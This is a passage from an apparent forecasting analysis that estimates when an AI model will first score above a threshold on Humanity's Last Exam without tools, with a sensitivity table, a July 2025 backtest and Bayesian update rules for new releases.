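| Chance of publication | 75% to 25% per model | end of May to late August 2027 | 3.0 months | 59% to 46% |
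| Abandonment rate | 0.12 to 0.03 a month | end of May to mid-July 2027 | 1.6 months | 36% to 70% |

The growth rate moves the median about twice as far as any other input. The next three inputs are too close to rank with confidence, and slightly different ranges would reorder them. The ceiling would matter far more if its range went below 80%.

The chance of publication has a modest effect on the date because each unpublished score delays the first report by only 50 days, the time until the next contender is released.

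Of the inputs, the abandonment rate has the least effect on the forecast date and the most effect on whether a report ever comes. Raising it also makes the median date earlier, because it mostly removes late reports. A forecaster who looked only at the median would wrongly think the outlook had improved.

### The same method in July 2025

The first published score above 50% on HLE without tools came on 7 April 2026, so we can test the method on that threshold. Suppose a forecaster made her estimate in mid-July 2025, just after Grok 4 scored 25.4%. That was the fourth full-set record since March, after 18.8%, 20.3% and 21.6%. With a ceiling of 85%, the line through the four records rises by 0.105 logits a month and reaches 50% in early July 2026.

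Her other inputs would have been the average gap of 42 days between records so far and the same speed factors and deviations as above. She could have left out abandonment and unpublished scores, since HLE was new and the leading labs were reporting it.

| | 50% on HLE, no tools |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | mid-January 2026 |
| 50th percentile | late May 2026 |
| 90th percentile | early January 2027 |
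| What happened | 7 April 2026 |

The result came about seven weeks before the median, at the 37th percentile of the distribution. The median is earlier than the date when the trend crosses 50% because a single model above the trend can reach that score first, and Mythos Preview was such a model.

This test is lenient because the estimate of the ceiling, the range of speed factors and the typical deviation all come from information that appeared after July 2025. A forecaster at the time might have estimated the deviation from the four records, which lie much closer to their line, and given too narrow a range. One success is also weak evidence, because any 80% interval almost a year wide had a good chance of containing the date.

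The choice of which scores to include would have changed the forecast more than the simulation did. Adding o1's 8.0%, which HLE's filter had lowered, moves the crossing from July 2026 to late November 2025.

A forecaster who extrapolated from scores in the news would have been further off. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research agent had raised the record from roughly 9% to 26.6%. Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% in July. Both systems used tools, and a line through their scores reaches 50% in late August 2025. The first score above 50% without tools came more than seven months later.

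If she had used Scale AI's text-only table, her forecast would have been wrong in the opposite direction. The table leaves out models that can read images, so its top score in August 2025 was only 15.43%, from Alibaba's Qwen3. Starting from that score at the same growth rate, she would have expected 50% in late January 2027, more than nine months too late. The same mistake is easy to make for the 75% threshold, because the table's title seems to describe the exact setting specified in the question.

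### Updating after a new release

**A record below the threshold.** A new record can move the forecast later. What matters is how the score compares with the trend, not with the old record. In each scenario the forecaster works out the new model's deviation d from that scenario's trend and multiplies the scenario's weight by

e^(−d² / (2 × 0.3²))

She then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%.

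Suppose an accepted source publishes a text-only score of 68% on 17 February 2027. With a ceiling of 85%, the three speeds give predicted scores of 75%, 70% and 67% for that day.

| Speed factor | Weight before | After a score of 68% | After a score of 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 30% | 6% | 29% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 44% | 19% |

A score of 68% would nearly rule out the fast scenario, even though it would beat the current record by almost seven points. A score of 72% would mainly count against the slow scenario. The same reasoning applies to scenarios with other ceilings.

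Either score would also show that somebody still runs the original test, so the forecaster should raise her estimate of the chance that a score is published. If she treats her starting estimate of 50% as equivalent to evidence from four past releases, two of which had a published score, a new published score raises it to 3/5, or 60%. Her forecast date may therefore move later even as the chance of a report goes up.

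**A missed release.** If a lab delays a model, the forecaster changes that model's date but not the ceiling or growth rate, unless the lab gives a reason that bears on them. If a contender comes out without an HLE score, the chance of publication falls from 50% to 2/5, or 40%, by the same count. She should wait a couple of months before counting the model as unscored, because outside testers can take that long.

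The forecaster can still learn about progress from a model with no reported score. In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, predictions of benchmark scores based on a measure of general ability had a typical error of 7 to 8 points, compared with almost 15 for predictions based on release date alone. Once Epoch AI has given the new model an index value, she can use it to estimate the model's score and adjust her growth rate estimate slightly.

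Time without a report is evidence too. If F is the chance she gave to a report by now and P the chance she gave to one within three years, the chance that one still comes before that deadline is

(P − F) / (1 − F)

In the scenario table, P is 55% and F is 28% at the end of June 2027. If there is no report by then, the remaining chance is about 37%. New scores or a dropped leaderboard would change that figure further.

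If Scale AI retired its leaderboard, or CAIS replaced the original questions on its dashboard with HLE-Diamond, the forecaster should raise the abandonment rate. Doubling it from 0.06 to 0.12 a month lowers the chance of a report from 55% to 36%. It also makes the median date, assuming a report does come, about a month earlier, at the end of May 2027.

If CAIS, Scale AI and Artificial Analysis all stopped testing new models on the original questions, only the labs' own launch documents could settle the forecast. She should then lower her estimate of the chance that each model's score is published, and count only labs that still report the original test. HLE-Diamond scores don't count, but she can use them as indirect evidence of how fast the models are improving.
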